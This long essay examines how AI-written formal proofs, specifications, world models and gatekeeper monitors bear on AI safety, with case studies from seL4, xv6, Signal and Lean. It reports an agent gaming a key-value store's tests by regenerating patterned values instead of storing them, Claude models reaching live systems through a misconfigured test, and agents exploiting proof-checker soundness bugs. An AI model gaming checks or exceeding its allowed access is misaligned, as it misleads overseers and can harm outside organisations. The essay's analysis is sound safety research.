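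Researchers still disagree about what the stop button should do. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that an agent must not cause its own shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. It also limits the remaining requirements to specified circumstances, since people may want different behaviour in different situations. After eleven years, a list of five requirements for one button is still open to revision, roughly as Shimi predicted. But the dispute concerns identifiable lines of a short specification, and Holtman had recommended formal methods for that kind of clarity.

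None of this work shows that a mechanism would hold against an AI much more capable than people. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) finds "no demonstrated solution at the relevant capability level" among designs meant to make an AI unable to get round its constraints. Holtman presented his 2019 design as suitable for arbitrarily advanced agents, but his proofs rest on assumptions that could fail in a hostile world. He described his mechanism as one safety layer among several, and warned that people who discovered a serious flaw in an AI's goals might not live long enough to press the button.

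## Whether machine-written proofs remove the old cost

When Shimi called formal methods abysmally slow in 2021, people still wrote most proofs about programs by hand. The usual example of the effort involved was seL4, the small operating-system kernel that held off the red team in the HACMS tests. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts that effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. That comes to about two lines of verified code per person per working day, compared with 38 for Tokeneer's engineers, who used lighter proofs.

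Changing the kernel afterwards could also take a lot of proof work. In 2009, seL4's developers reported that a new system call combining a few existing ones took a day to design and write and less than a week to prove. Another change affected less than 5 percent of the code but broke invariants that the rest of the kernel relied on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

### An operating-system kernel in 102 days

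The closest recent comparison is xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a proof about xv6's 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The proof fills about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or about 240 for each line of the kernel, and took 102 days, including the time to build the framework. If both authors had worked on nothing else, that would be a little over half a person-year.

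Kaashoek and Zeldovich's main theorem restricts what the system can print on the console. If somebody types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. The theorem covers every way in which eight processor cores can interleave their work, as well as power failures. It is a safety property, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. They therefore ran the system to confirm that it does print something. They also found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would have crashed it.

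They proved all this about the compiled machine code, which partly explains the proof's length. In Hoare's logic, the assignment r := r − y in the division program takes one substitution. In compiled code it becomes a subtract instruction, and the proof must show that the processor fetches this instruction from the right address, that no other core has overwritten it, and that the registers still hold the same values if an interrupt occurs just before it runs. The model of the processor also uses machine arithmetic, so the overflow that broke the square root program at n = 100,000 would make the proof fail.

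AI agents did most of this tedious work. An agent proposes a proof, and Rocq either accepts it or returns an error, in which case the agent tries again.

The comparison with seL4 is rough. The xv6 proof covers several cores and the compiler's output, which the original seL4 proof did not, but it does not show that every process makes progress or that one process can't leak data to another. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could also start from an existing logic for concurrent programs and an official model of the processor, while nearly half of seL4's 20 person-years went into tools and libraries. The 102 days also leave out the cost of running the agents. Still, the gap is about thirty-five-fold, so the saving is large unless these differences account for most of it.

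The work still needed people. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote prompts that totaled about three times the length of their paper, and they were heavily involved in designing the intermediate specifications. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a similar arrangement at an earlier stage, when Anthropic's Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert as "project manager". Experts may now have little to do on smaller proofs. Category, which builds blockchain software, spent four person-weeks in July 2025 proving by hand that every transaction its system accepts can pay its fee. Its engineers now think that agents could do more than 95 percent of that proof, but they have not repeated the work to check this estimate.

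### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic and Theorem, a company that works on verified software, applied the method to existing, widely used code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The specifications came from *fuzzing*, a kind of testing in which a machine feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries. Each library needs at least one harness, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the code under test. For a parser, it might look like this:

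```
test(data):
    parse(data)
```

A fuzzer searches for a string that makes the test crash. Anthropic and Theorem automatically converted each harness into a theorem that no such string exists:

```
for every string of bytes shorter than 64 MB:
    test(data) exits normally
```

The number of such strings has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that exiting normally rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. Ruling out failed assertions can make the theorem quite strong. If a harness compresses the data, decompresses the result and asserts that it matches the original, then proving that the assertion never fails proves that decompression undoes compression.

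Claude wrote the proofs for 239 of these entry points. The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A binary with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction, compared with more than 180 for xv6. The difference is plausible because most of these theorems only rule out crashes in a program that runs by itself, while the xv6 proof specifies every kernel function and covers several cores running at once.

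In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. OSS-Fuzz had already been testing these libraries, so the bugs are good evidence that the proofs covered cases that fuzzing had not reached.

The guarantees apply only to binaries for RISC-V, an open processor design, running on a mathematical model of Linux. Most servers and phones use other processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions. According to OpenNET, the proofs also don't cover multithreading, dynamic linking (loading library code while the program runs) or abnormal hardware behaviour.

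Other researchers have begun work on the processor limit. In October the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for 64-bit x86 processors, which are much more common than RISC-V but harder to model. Leip (2026) believes it is the first published proof of its kind (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Working on binaries also removes the need to trust the compiler and lets one method cover programs in many languages.

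"Does not crash" is an easy specification to write, as the developers of iFACTS found when they concentrated on run-time errors. The project using Claude also met harder specifications. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard for the format. It also wrote a new interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of the language. The researchers compared this interpreter with the standard one on more than 1.7 million random programs, and the results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases. The remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

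### Signal's code and a new zlib

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents it had used on the messaging app Signal. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a figure of about 6.5 million lines and notes that the verified binary covered one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of Signal's library.

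Human experts decided what to prove, and the agents found the proofs in four weeks. Schock (2026) reports in *AlphaProof Code* that people needed to review only about 1 percent of the code base. DeepMind also put two previously fixed bugs back into an isolated copy of the code. Both times, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. Such a proof spares people a hopeless search for a proof of correctness. However, two known bugs are a small test, and DeepMind chose them.

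The lean-zip project started a step earlier, with ten AI agents rewriting zlib in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. According to slides by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, the main theorem is that for any data smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. A program that copied its input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. The model behind the agents had no special training in theorem proving.

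The programmer kirancodes then fuzzed the result. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the code that compiled Lean programs need to run. The theorem was still true of the mathematical functions the agents had written, but the runtime was part of the trusted base.

### Whether derivation has gained too

The proofs about xv6, the OSS-Fuzz libraries and Signal are all post-hoc verification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6, which wasn't designed for proof, with only bug fixes and a few minor changes. Deriving a program from its specification is a different task, and AI has made less visible progress on it.

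Refine4LLM, which Yufan Cai and colleagues published in 2025, comes closest to Morgan's method. The system uses refinement laws to break a formal specification into smaller ones, a language model proposes code for each piece, and an automatic prover checks the proof obligations. In the square root program, for example, the model might propose a, b := 0, n + 1 for the first part, and the prover would confirm that this establishes a² ≤ n < b². If the model proposed a, b := 0, n, the check would fail, because for n = 1 it would require 1 < 1. The programmer would then know which assignment was wrong, whereas after a failed proof about a finished program they might have to search all of it. But Cai and colleagues tested the system on short benchmark problems, and derivation by hand never had trouble with programs that short.

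In some benchmarks, a model gets a formal specification and must write both the program and its proof. Bursuc and colleagues released one in September 2025 with about 12,500 specifications. Models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus (a similar tool for Rust) and 27 percent in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass most proof obligations to automatic provers, while in Lean the model must write more of the proof itself. These scores are over a year old, and the projects of late 2026 suggest current models would do considerably better. A high score also wouldn't show that a model had derived the program, since it could write the program first and prove it afterwards.

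At zkSecurity, a researcher has Claude Code write RISC-V assembly code and the Lean proof of its correctness together, with no higher-level language. The programs run inside systems that prove a computation correct while revealing little about it, so when one fails, finding out why may be impossible. The idea comes from a 2013 paper, which the researcher read about ten years ago and wanted to try. In this case, at least, the obstacle was the labour of writing the proofs by hand.

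De Moura's broader argument for combining the two is that proofs let agents optimise code safely. An agent can try any faster version of the slow square root program, which raises a by 1 until it is done, and the checker will reject that version unless the agent proves that it gives the same answer for every n. Nobody has to understand the halving trick to accept a program that uses it. The original program acts as the specification, so nobody has to write a separate one, but any mistake in the original carries over. The theorem doesn't cover speed, so somebody still has to measure that.

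Theorem's *lf-lean* extends the argument to new features. It claims that many additions to a growing program are transformations of existing features that preserve their meaning, so their specifications follow easily from the old ones. The company has tested a related idea on translation. Its tool takes a program in Rocq and generates the theorem that a correct Lean version must satisfy, then grades a model's translation and proof against it. Translation suits this approach because the new program should do exactly what the old one did. I doubt that the approach carries over to most features. For example, a new pay rate in a payroll system changes what the system does, and the amount can't be derived from a theorem about last year's system.

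These methods keep the central idea of refinement but drop the small steps. Morgan needed eight laws for a ten-line program partly because a person had to follow each step. An agent can go from a simple program to a fast one in a single step, and the checker can verify the long proof that connects them.

### Long proofs and changing code

| Project | What it covers | Lines of proof | Reported effort |
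|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
| xv6 (2026) | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.6 million | 102 days |
| Anthropic and Theorem (2026) | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | about 180 million | – |
| AlphaProof Code (2026) | One-to-one messaging in Signal | over 3 million | four weeks |

A proof's length matters less when no person has to write or read it, but a computer still has to check it. Users of a tool like Dafny have to trust its automatic provers. Generating the proof obligations inside a proof assistant removes that need, because a small checker examines every step, but it takes much more computation. Lean's developers (2026) acknowledged in June that this approach "has not scaled so far" in either Rocq or Lean. Andres Erbsen, who had worked on Fiat Cryptography, reduced the problem to a small challenge for others to work on.

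Some proofs are already too long for the available tools. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, mentions one Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for mathematical libraries of over a billion. A fast independent checker can check Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line mathematics library, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. At that rate, a billion lines would take about eleven hours, which would be tolerable for an occasional check. But de Moura says the current way of using independent checkers does not scale to that size. Users would need a more compact format and a way to recheck only the parts that have changed.

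The older worry is that changing the code might invalidate its proof. De Millo and colleagues thought that altering a single line might be enough, and Bliudze gives the same reason for industry's reluctance to use proof on code that changes daily. Proofs about binaries look especially fragile, because inserting one instruction can move all the code after it, and even a new compiler version may produce a different binary from the same source.

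Agents should make many of these repairs easier, since they can keep proposing and checking fixes until the proof passes again. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have already moved their entire development from Rocq to Lean, a far bigger job than most code changes require. Their framework also lets them reason about one function at a time. If somebody rewrites a function and it still meets its specification, the proofs about its callers remain valid.

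The laborious seL4 change was different because it broke invariants that many functions shared. An agent might now repair such a proof in days, but somebody would first have to decide whether the kernel should still guarantee the old invariant. Otherwise, an agent told only to make the proof work could weaken the invariant until it no longer protected anything. The machine-written proofs are also very new. The maintainers of seL4 have been repairing theirs since 2009, but nobody has yet kept a proof of a hundred million lines up to date for even a few years.

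### Bugs in the proof checker

All this depends on the checker. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (May 2026), Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero used two AI provers on cryptographic code. They wrote that "AI output cannot compromise soundness" because every proof must pass Lean's kernel, the part of the proof assistant that checks proofs. Kleppmann had also described the checker as a small piece of code that is itself verified.

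In August de Moura published two reports on soundness bugs in Lean's official kernel. A *soundness bug* lets the kernel accept a proof of something false. One such proof is enough to prove anything, because any statement follows from a contradiction. For example, if the kernel accepts a proof that 0 = 1, an agent can use it to prove that the division program stops even when y is 0.

This danger is remote for people who write proofs by hand, because they would have to hit on the bug by accident and then fail to notice that the result was absurd. An agent may try millions of variations and keep whatever the checker accepts. Hoare's argument about mosquitoes assumed ordinary use, not this kind of search. De Moura reports that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including the kernel.

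Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. Since October 2026 Lean has shipped with four kernels besides the official one, and users can run all of them on the same proof. One, called con-leche, is the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can never accept a proof of 0 = 1, as long as set theory is consistent and the program runs as written.

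A mistake in the compiler or runtime could still undermine con-leche, as a mistake in the runtime did with lean-zip. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, and then proved that the Rust version, con-ron, refines con-leche's checking algorithm. This is refinement in very nearly the sense Back gave it in 1978. Con-ron uses a different compiler and runtime, so the same fault is unlikely to occur in both versions. Con-leche also illustrates de Moura's point about optimisation, because it executes about 30 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking Mathlib.

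This is partly circular, because the official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, and a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. Rechecking the proof with independently written kernels makes this much less likely, though their developers could all have misunderstood Lean's rules in the same way. The remaining risk seems small compared with the chance of an error in the specification or the processor model. For instance, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official RISC-V model while working on xv6. The August bugs don't directly affect their Rocq proofs or Anthropic's, which depend on a different checker.

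Con-leche's proof already needs maintenance. As Lean's developers simplify the official kernel, Breitner makes the same changes in con-leche and patches the proof each time.

### Which explanations this weakens

The cost of writing proofs is now a much weaker reason to expect proof to stay rare. Wayne's strongest figure was IronFleet's four lines of verified code per calendar day. Kaashoek and Zeldovich averaged 65, on a concurrent kernel that wasn't written with proof in mind. Dalrymple expected machines to gain the ability to write proofs without a dedicated programme, and that has held up well so far. The old cost still helps explain why proof was rare in the past, because a company that rejected it in 1995 was right about what it would have cost.

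The shortage of trained people also matters less. Morgan never expected finding invariants to become routine, but agents found enough of them to prove theorems about 239 entry points. An ordinary programmer can write a fuzzing harness without learning logic. But two specialists had to design the framework for xv6 and explain it at length, so large concurrent systems probably still need experts, though fewer of them.

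De Millo and colleagues complained that nobody reads proofs of programs. That is even more true now, but it matters less. Claude found hundreds of bugs by writing the proofs, and nobody had to read all 180 million lines. People still have to read the theorem and the definitions behind it, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that this is now the bottleneck. Making proofs easier to write doesn't refute the critics who told Dijkstra in 1989 that people don't know what they want from a complex system.

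Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't make anyone need them, but other uses of AI may create that need. Anthropic justifies the project by pointing out that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software, which undermines Hoare's case for leaving rare errors alone. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, adds that programmers no longer fully understand the code that agents write for them, so they need another reason to trust it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, considers verification already mainstream, but says that hearing a system is "formally verified" doesn't give him much confidence in it.

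Machine-written proofs make derivation easier, but they also remove one of the main reasons for deriving a program. Agents can now reconstruct the reasoning behind programs even when the programmers never wrote it down, so a team can write code as it always has and ask for the proof afterwards.

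## Whether the specification and the model of the world can be trusted

A machine-checked proof shows that a program satisfies a formal specification, given a mathematical model of whatever the program runs on and acts on. Now that agents can write the proof, most of the remaining risk lies in the specification and the model. The specification may allow behavior nobody wants, or the real world may behave in a way the model rules out. Either mistake can cause a failure even though the proof is valid.

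### Bugs in three verified systems

Some of the best evidence on where such mistakes occur comes from distributed systems, in which several servers cooperate over a network. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code, simulating awkward network and disk behaviour, and checking whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others.

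| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to its surroundings | 11 | Verdi's server expected each network read to return a whole request, and crashed when it got part of one |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the prover had crashed |
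| Protocols | 0 | – |

Most of the bugs were in the *shim layer*, unverified code that links a verified program to the operating system and the network. The proofs assume that this layer behaves in certain ways. Chapar's algorithm, for example, assumes a reliable network, but its shim layer sent packets in a way that could lose or duplicate them. An old update could arrive again and overwrite a newer one. One crash, however, occurred in code that Verdi's tools had generated from verified source. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of stack memory while helping it catch up. The proof didn't account for memory limits, just as the square root proof didn't account for the size of machine integers.

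The proofs worked where they applied. Fonseca and colleagues searched for bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, and found none. A year of bug reports for four unverified systems contained 12 protocol bugs. The bugs in the verified systems clustered in a few hundred lines at the boundary, so testers know where to look. The researchers' testing toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed it after finding them, so it might do worse on new ones.

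The gap in IronFleet's specification is more worrying for AI safety. Suppose a client sends the request "add 1" to a counter and the network delivers it twice. The server should add 1 only once, and IronFleet's did. But when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the check for repeated requests, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew about this and that the correctness condition, as they understood it, did not cover repeated requests, so specialists in the same field had interpreted the same technical term differently.

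A verified component normally fails only if the program has a bug and the specification or the tools have a matching one. This is valuable protection as long as the two mistakes are independent. If the same AI agent drafts the specification and the program, one misunderstanding can cause both mistakes.

### Reading a theorem that an AI has proved

Pure mathematics has no network or disk to model, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means what was intended. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard tries to state Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines, as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

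In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code by Buzzard's count. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who heard that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves its main theorem.

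Checking a statement can also take a lot of reading. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system was able to prove it.

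That is reasonable for a famous theorem, because a slip in the definitions would probably make the theorem false, and then no proof would exist. The same reasoning doesn't apply to safety specifications, because leaving out a requirement makes a specification weaker and easier to prove. IronFleet's specification, for example, was weaker because it allowed repeated requests. We therefore learn very little from a successful proof about what the specification leaves out.

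An agent may also repair an argument without telling anyone. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a correct proof based on the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

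Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One estimate in the written paper requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem requires five. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. Engineers who asked an agent to formalise a written safety argument could face the same problem. If the agent proved the right conclusion in a different way, the engineers might keep relying on an intermediate claim in the written argument that nobody had proved.

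### Requirements that nobody thought to write

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values under names and returns them on request. The agent made the store about six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored data. According to Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, the agent had noticed that the test values followed a pattern, so it calculated each value when a test requested it instead of storing it.

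Krentsel and colleagues distinguish two faults here. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. In this case, nobody had written that the database must store whatever its users supply. The *model gap* is the difference between the assumed environment and the real one. The test data followed a convenient pattern that real users' data does not. Unpredictable test data would have exposed this trick but left the requirement unwritten, while writing the requirement alone would have left tests that couldn't detect a violation.

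A proof would have been stronger than these tests if the specification had required a read to return the last value written, for every possible value. No formula can regenerate every possible value, so the program would have had to store them. But someone had to think of writing that requirement, and Krentsel and colleagues admit it had not occurred to them to state that a store must keep the data written to it. A human programmer would probably have rejected the shortcut without being told to.

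Review by other agents may not help, since reviewers working from the same incomplete documents can miss the same omission. An agent that is wrong about its environment can also do damage outside the test. In three of 141,006 evaluation runs that Anthropic reviewed, Claude models got into the live systems of three organisations through a badly configured test environment. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

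### Ways to check a specification

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right. Even a short request can be ambiguous. For example, removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 might mean keeping one 2 or removing both. A formal specification has to state one meaning, and an AI that writes it may choose the wrong one.

Lahiri proposes testing specifications on examples before anyone writes the program. A specification is *sound* for a set of examples if it accepts every correct output. Its *completeness* is the share of outputs deliberately altered to be wrong that it rejects. One AI-written specification, for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common, required every element of the result to occur in both lists, with no repeats. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct result is [2, 3], and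 we can test the specification on four wrong ones.

| Result | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | accepts | accepts |
| 2, 3, 5 | rejects | rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | rejects | rejects |
| 2 | accepts | rejects |
| empty list | accepts | rejects |

Expert reviewers had rated the original specification "strong", but it scores 50 percent for completeness on these examples because a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The corrected version also requires every common element to appear in the result. Across the collection, the automatic measures identified three wrongly rated specifications and two inconsistent ones, all of which the human reviewers had missed.

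Users can also answer questions about examples. The tool TiCoder looks for inputs on which several candidate programs disagree and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 percent. The tasks were small benchmark problems, and sampling many candidate programs takes a lot of compute for larger problems. AI-written postconditions are useful as an extra check, but on a collection of real bugs in large Java projects they caught only one in eight.

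Another method is to break a program on purpose and see whether it still passes verification. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables pieces of code at random. On three IronFleet functions, the tool took an average of 18 attempts for one, 377 for another and 8,015 for the third to rediscover the missing requirement about repeated requests. They also combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that one operation could leave the counter at any value, an absurd result that is much easier to notice than a missing line in the specification.

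All these methods depend on somebody recognising a wrong result. That is easy for a list or a counter, and engineers can at least test a specification for a power grid against past accidents. People disagree about what counts as harm even in particular cases, so examples can't settle a general specification of harm. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, uses information theory to argue that any such specification must be incomplete, and proposes physical limits that don't depend on software. The incompleteness argument is a serious objection to a proof that an AI will never harm anyone, but it hardly affects a proof that a tank will stay below 50 degrees.

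### Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds on modelling the world

The tank still needs an accurate world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive guarantees. Physicists have equations that seem to cover everyday matter, but nobody can use them to calculate how a patient will react to a drug. Engineers and doctors instead use approximate models, each suited to a particular purpose.

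Dickson further argues that even with complete rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Suppose a system doubles any error every hour. A measurement that is off by 0.01 degrees makes the prediction off by about 10 degrees after ten hours, and measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only another ten hours. Dickson therefore expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. Dickson cites the Perseverance lander, whose guarantee covered the onboard software but not the landing on Mars. A defective transistor could still have ruined the mission. Fetzer had made a similar argument about programs in general in 1988.

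Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, raised a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The objection is that a world model only moves the problem, because its developers then have to convince everyone that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

The talk's main example was Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for DNA synthesisers. Hatfield-Dodds thought it required a proof that each sequence is safe for humans, and estimated that this would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Omohundro's list of permitted sequences would make such a proof unnecessary.

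Social harms are even harder to model. One commenter on Ammann's essay asked how anybody could build a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that no message shorter than some number of bits can manipulate a person, but conceded that nobody knows the number. Even a small number wouldn't guarantee safety, because a false "yes" when asked whether a reactor is safe to restart takes only one bit.

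### Ammann's reply

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that a guarantee is only about a model, but denies that this makes it worthless. A sound overapproximation can let a quantity take any value within limits, so it doesn't need exact starting conditions. If the tank's thermometer may be wrong by half a degree, for example, the gatekeeper can lower its limit by the same amount.

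A guarantee can also be probabilistic, either as an upper limit on the probability of an accident or, more weakly, as an estimate that becomes a valid limit with enough computation. It can cover a short period because the gatekeeper checks again before every action, and a runtime monitor can switch to the backup if measurements differ from predictions. Ammann adds that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least lets other people inspect them.

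This answers the objection about initial conditions well for stable systems such as the tank, where cooling counteracts errors. It doesn't help with systems that magnify errors, and Ammann excludes domains dominated by chaotic behaviour. The essay's table-tennis example is also weaker than it looks. Google DeepMind trained a robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and this was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error, so it was not a sound overapproximation. Such a proof matters more for a gatekeeper, which may not be able to recover from a mistake, than for a robot that can lose a few points.

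Hatfield-Dodds replied that it was "risible" to claim that *non-vacuous* sound overapproximations are feasible. A sound overapproximation is a model that includes everything the real system could do, and it is non-vacuous if it still permits something useful.

Ammann proposes screening DNA for proteins that could help a virus enter a human cell. Where biologists can't tell whether a protein could do this, a sound model has to assume the worst, so the screen might reject a great many harmless sequences. It could also pass some dangerous ones, because a virus that destroys wheat doesn't have to enter human cells. Ammann concedes that the full scheme is beyond present capabilities.

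### The tank with a wrong model

In the tank's world model, the disturbance d lies between −1 and 2 degrees a minute. The gatekeeper therefore allows the AI to change the temperature T by u only if T + u ≤ 48. Suppose d can actually reach 4, because a valve on a neighbouring steam pipe occasionally sticks, which it never did while the engineers were taking measurements.

The AI proposes u = 2 when the tank is at 45 degrees. The sum is 47, so the action passes, and according to the model the tank will end up between 46 and 49 degrees. But the valve sticks, and the tank reaches 45 + 2 + 4 = 51 degrees. The proof is valid, and checking it again with five independent kernels would not have prevented the breach.

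The monitor detects that 51 is outside the predicted range and switches to the backup, which cools by 3 degrees a minute. The outcome then depends on the valve.

| Minutes after the breach | If d returns to 2 or less | If d stays at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 51 |
| 1 | at most 50 | 52 |
| 2 | at most 49 | 53 |
| 3 | at most 48 | 54 |

If the valve closes again, the tank is too hot for about a minute, which may do no harm. If the valve stays stuck, the backup is too weak, because the engineers chose its strength using the same wrong limit on d. A backup protects against errors in the model only if it is stronger than the model requires.

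The monitor is more useful if the valve first sticks while the tank is cooler. From 40 degrees, the same action would take the tank to 46, but the model predicted at most 44. The backup would take over while the tank was still safe. Even if the valve stayed stuck, the tank would not pass 50 degrees until the fifth minute, so someone might have time to shut off the steam.

If the engineers had known about the valve, they could have allowed for d = 4 in the model. The gatekeeper would then have required T + u ≤ 46 and rejected the action. The engineers would also have needed a backup that cools by at least 4 degrees a minute, which would have meant buying a stronger cooler.

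A probabilistic guarantee would need a lot of data. To be 95 percent confident that d exceeds 2 in no more than one minute in 10,000, the engineers would have to watch the tank for about 30,000 minutes, or three weeks, without once seeing d exceed 2. For one minute in a million, they would need almost six years. Both figures assume that one minute's disturbance doesn't affect the next and that conditions stay the same. If the AI could influence the valve, even six years of data would be no protection, because the AI might open it deliberately.

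Hatfield-Dodds is therefore right that the world model moves the problem, but the new problem can be much easier, because engineers can inspect a valve or measure a disturbance more easily than they can predict everything a neural network might do. They also don't have to repeat the measurements when they replace the AI, as long as neither the old AI nor the new one can affect d.

### Which models deserve trust

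Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify a specification or a model as complete for an open, changing system. Adding detail to a model only raises the question of whether the larger model is complete. They make an exception for closed problems such as an 8-bit adder, which has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs and one right answer for each. Most proposed uses of guaranteed safe AI fall between a closed problem like the adder and an open one like conversation.

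| Domain | Basis for the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit adder | All possible inputs and fixed logic | Leaves out timing, heat and faults |
| Compiled programs | Official description of the processor | Mistakes in the description, faulty hardware |
| Tanks, trains and grid equipment | Measurements with a safety margin | Wear, and conditions that nobody measured |
| Supply chains and clinical trials | Statistics about many people | People change their behaviour |
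| New DNA sequences | Partial knowledge of biology | Unknown ways of causing harm |
| Conversation and persuasion | No accepted model | Nobody can list the dangerous messages |

The models of programs and engineered equipment are good enough to support useful proofs, as long as people keep testing them. The recent proofs about open-source libraries, for instance, assume correct hardware and a faithful model of Linux. Models of supply chains are less dependable, because a model based on averages may fail when many people panic at once. No existing model of new DNA sequences or of persuasion could support a strong guarantee. ARIA originally proposed to demonstrate its method on electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and the sharing of 5G radio channels, and avoided DNA sequences and persuasion.

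Hatfield-Dodds asked for a demonstration project, acknowledging that it might mean losing a bet. In a convincing demonstration, the project team would publish the world model and a limit on the accident rate in advance, then run a gatekeeper on a real plant for several years while a red team tried to push the plant outside the model. Critics should change their minds if the accident rate stayed within the limit and the gatekeeper still let the AI do useful work. Supporters should change theirs if accidents kept coming from causes outside the model, or if broadening the model to cover those causes made the gatekeeper reject most useful actions.

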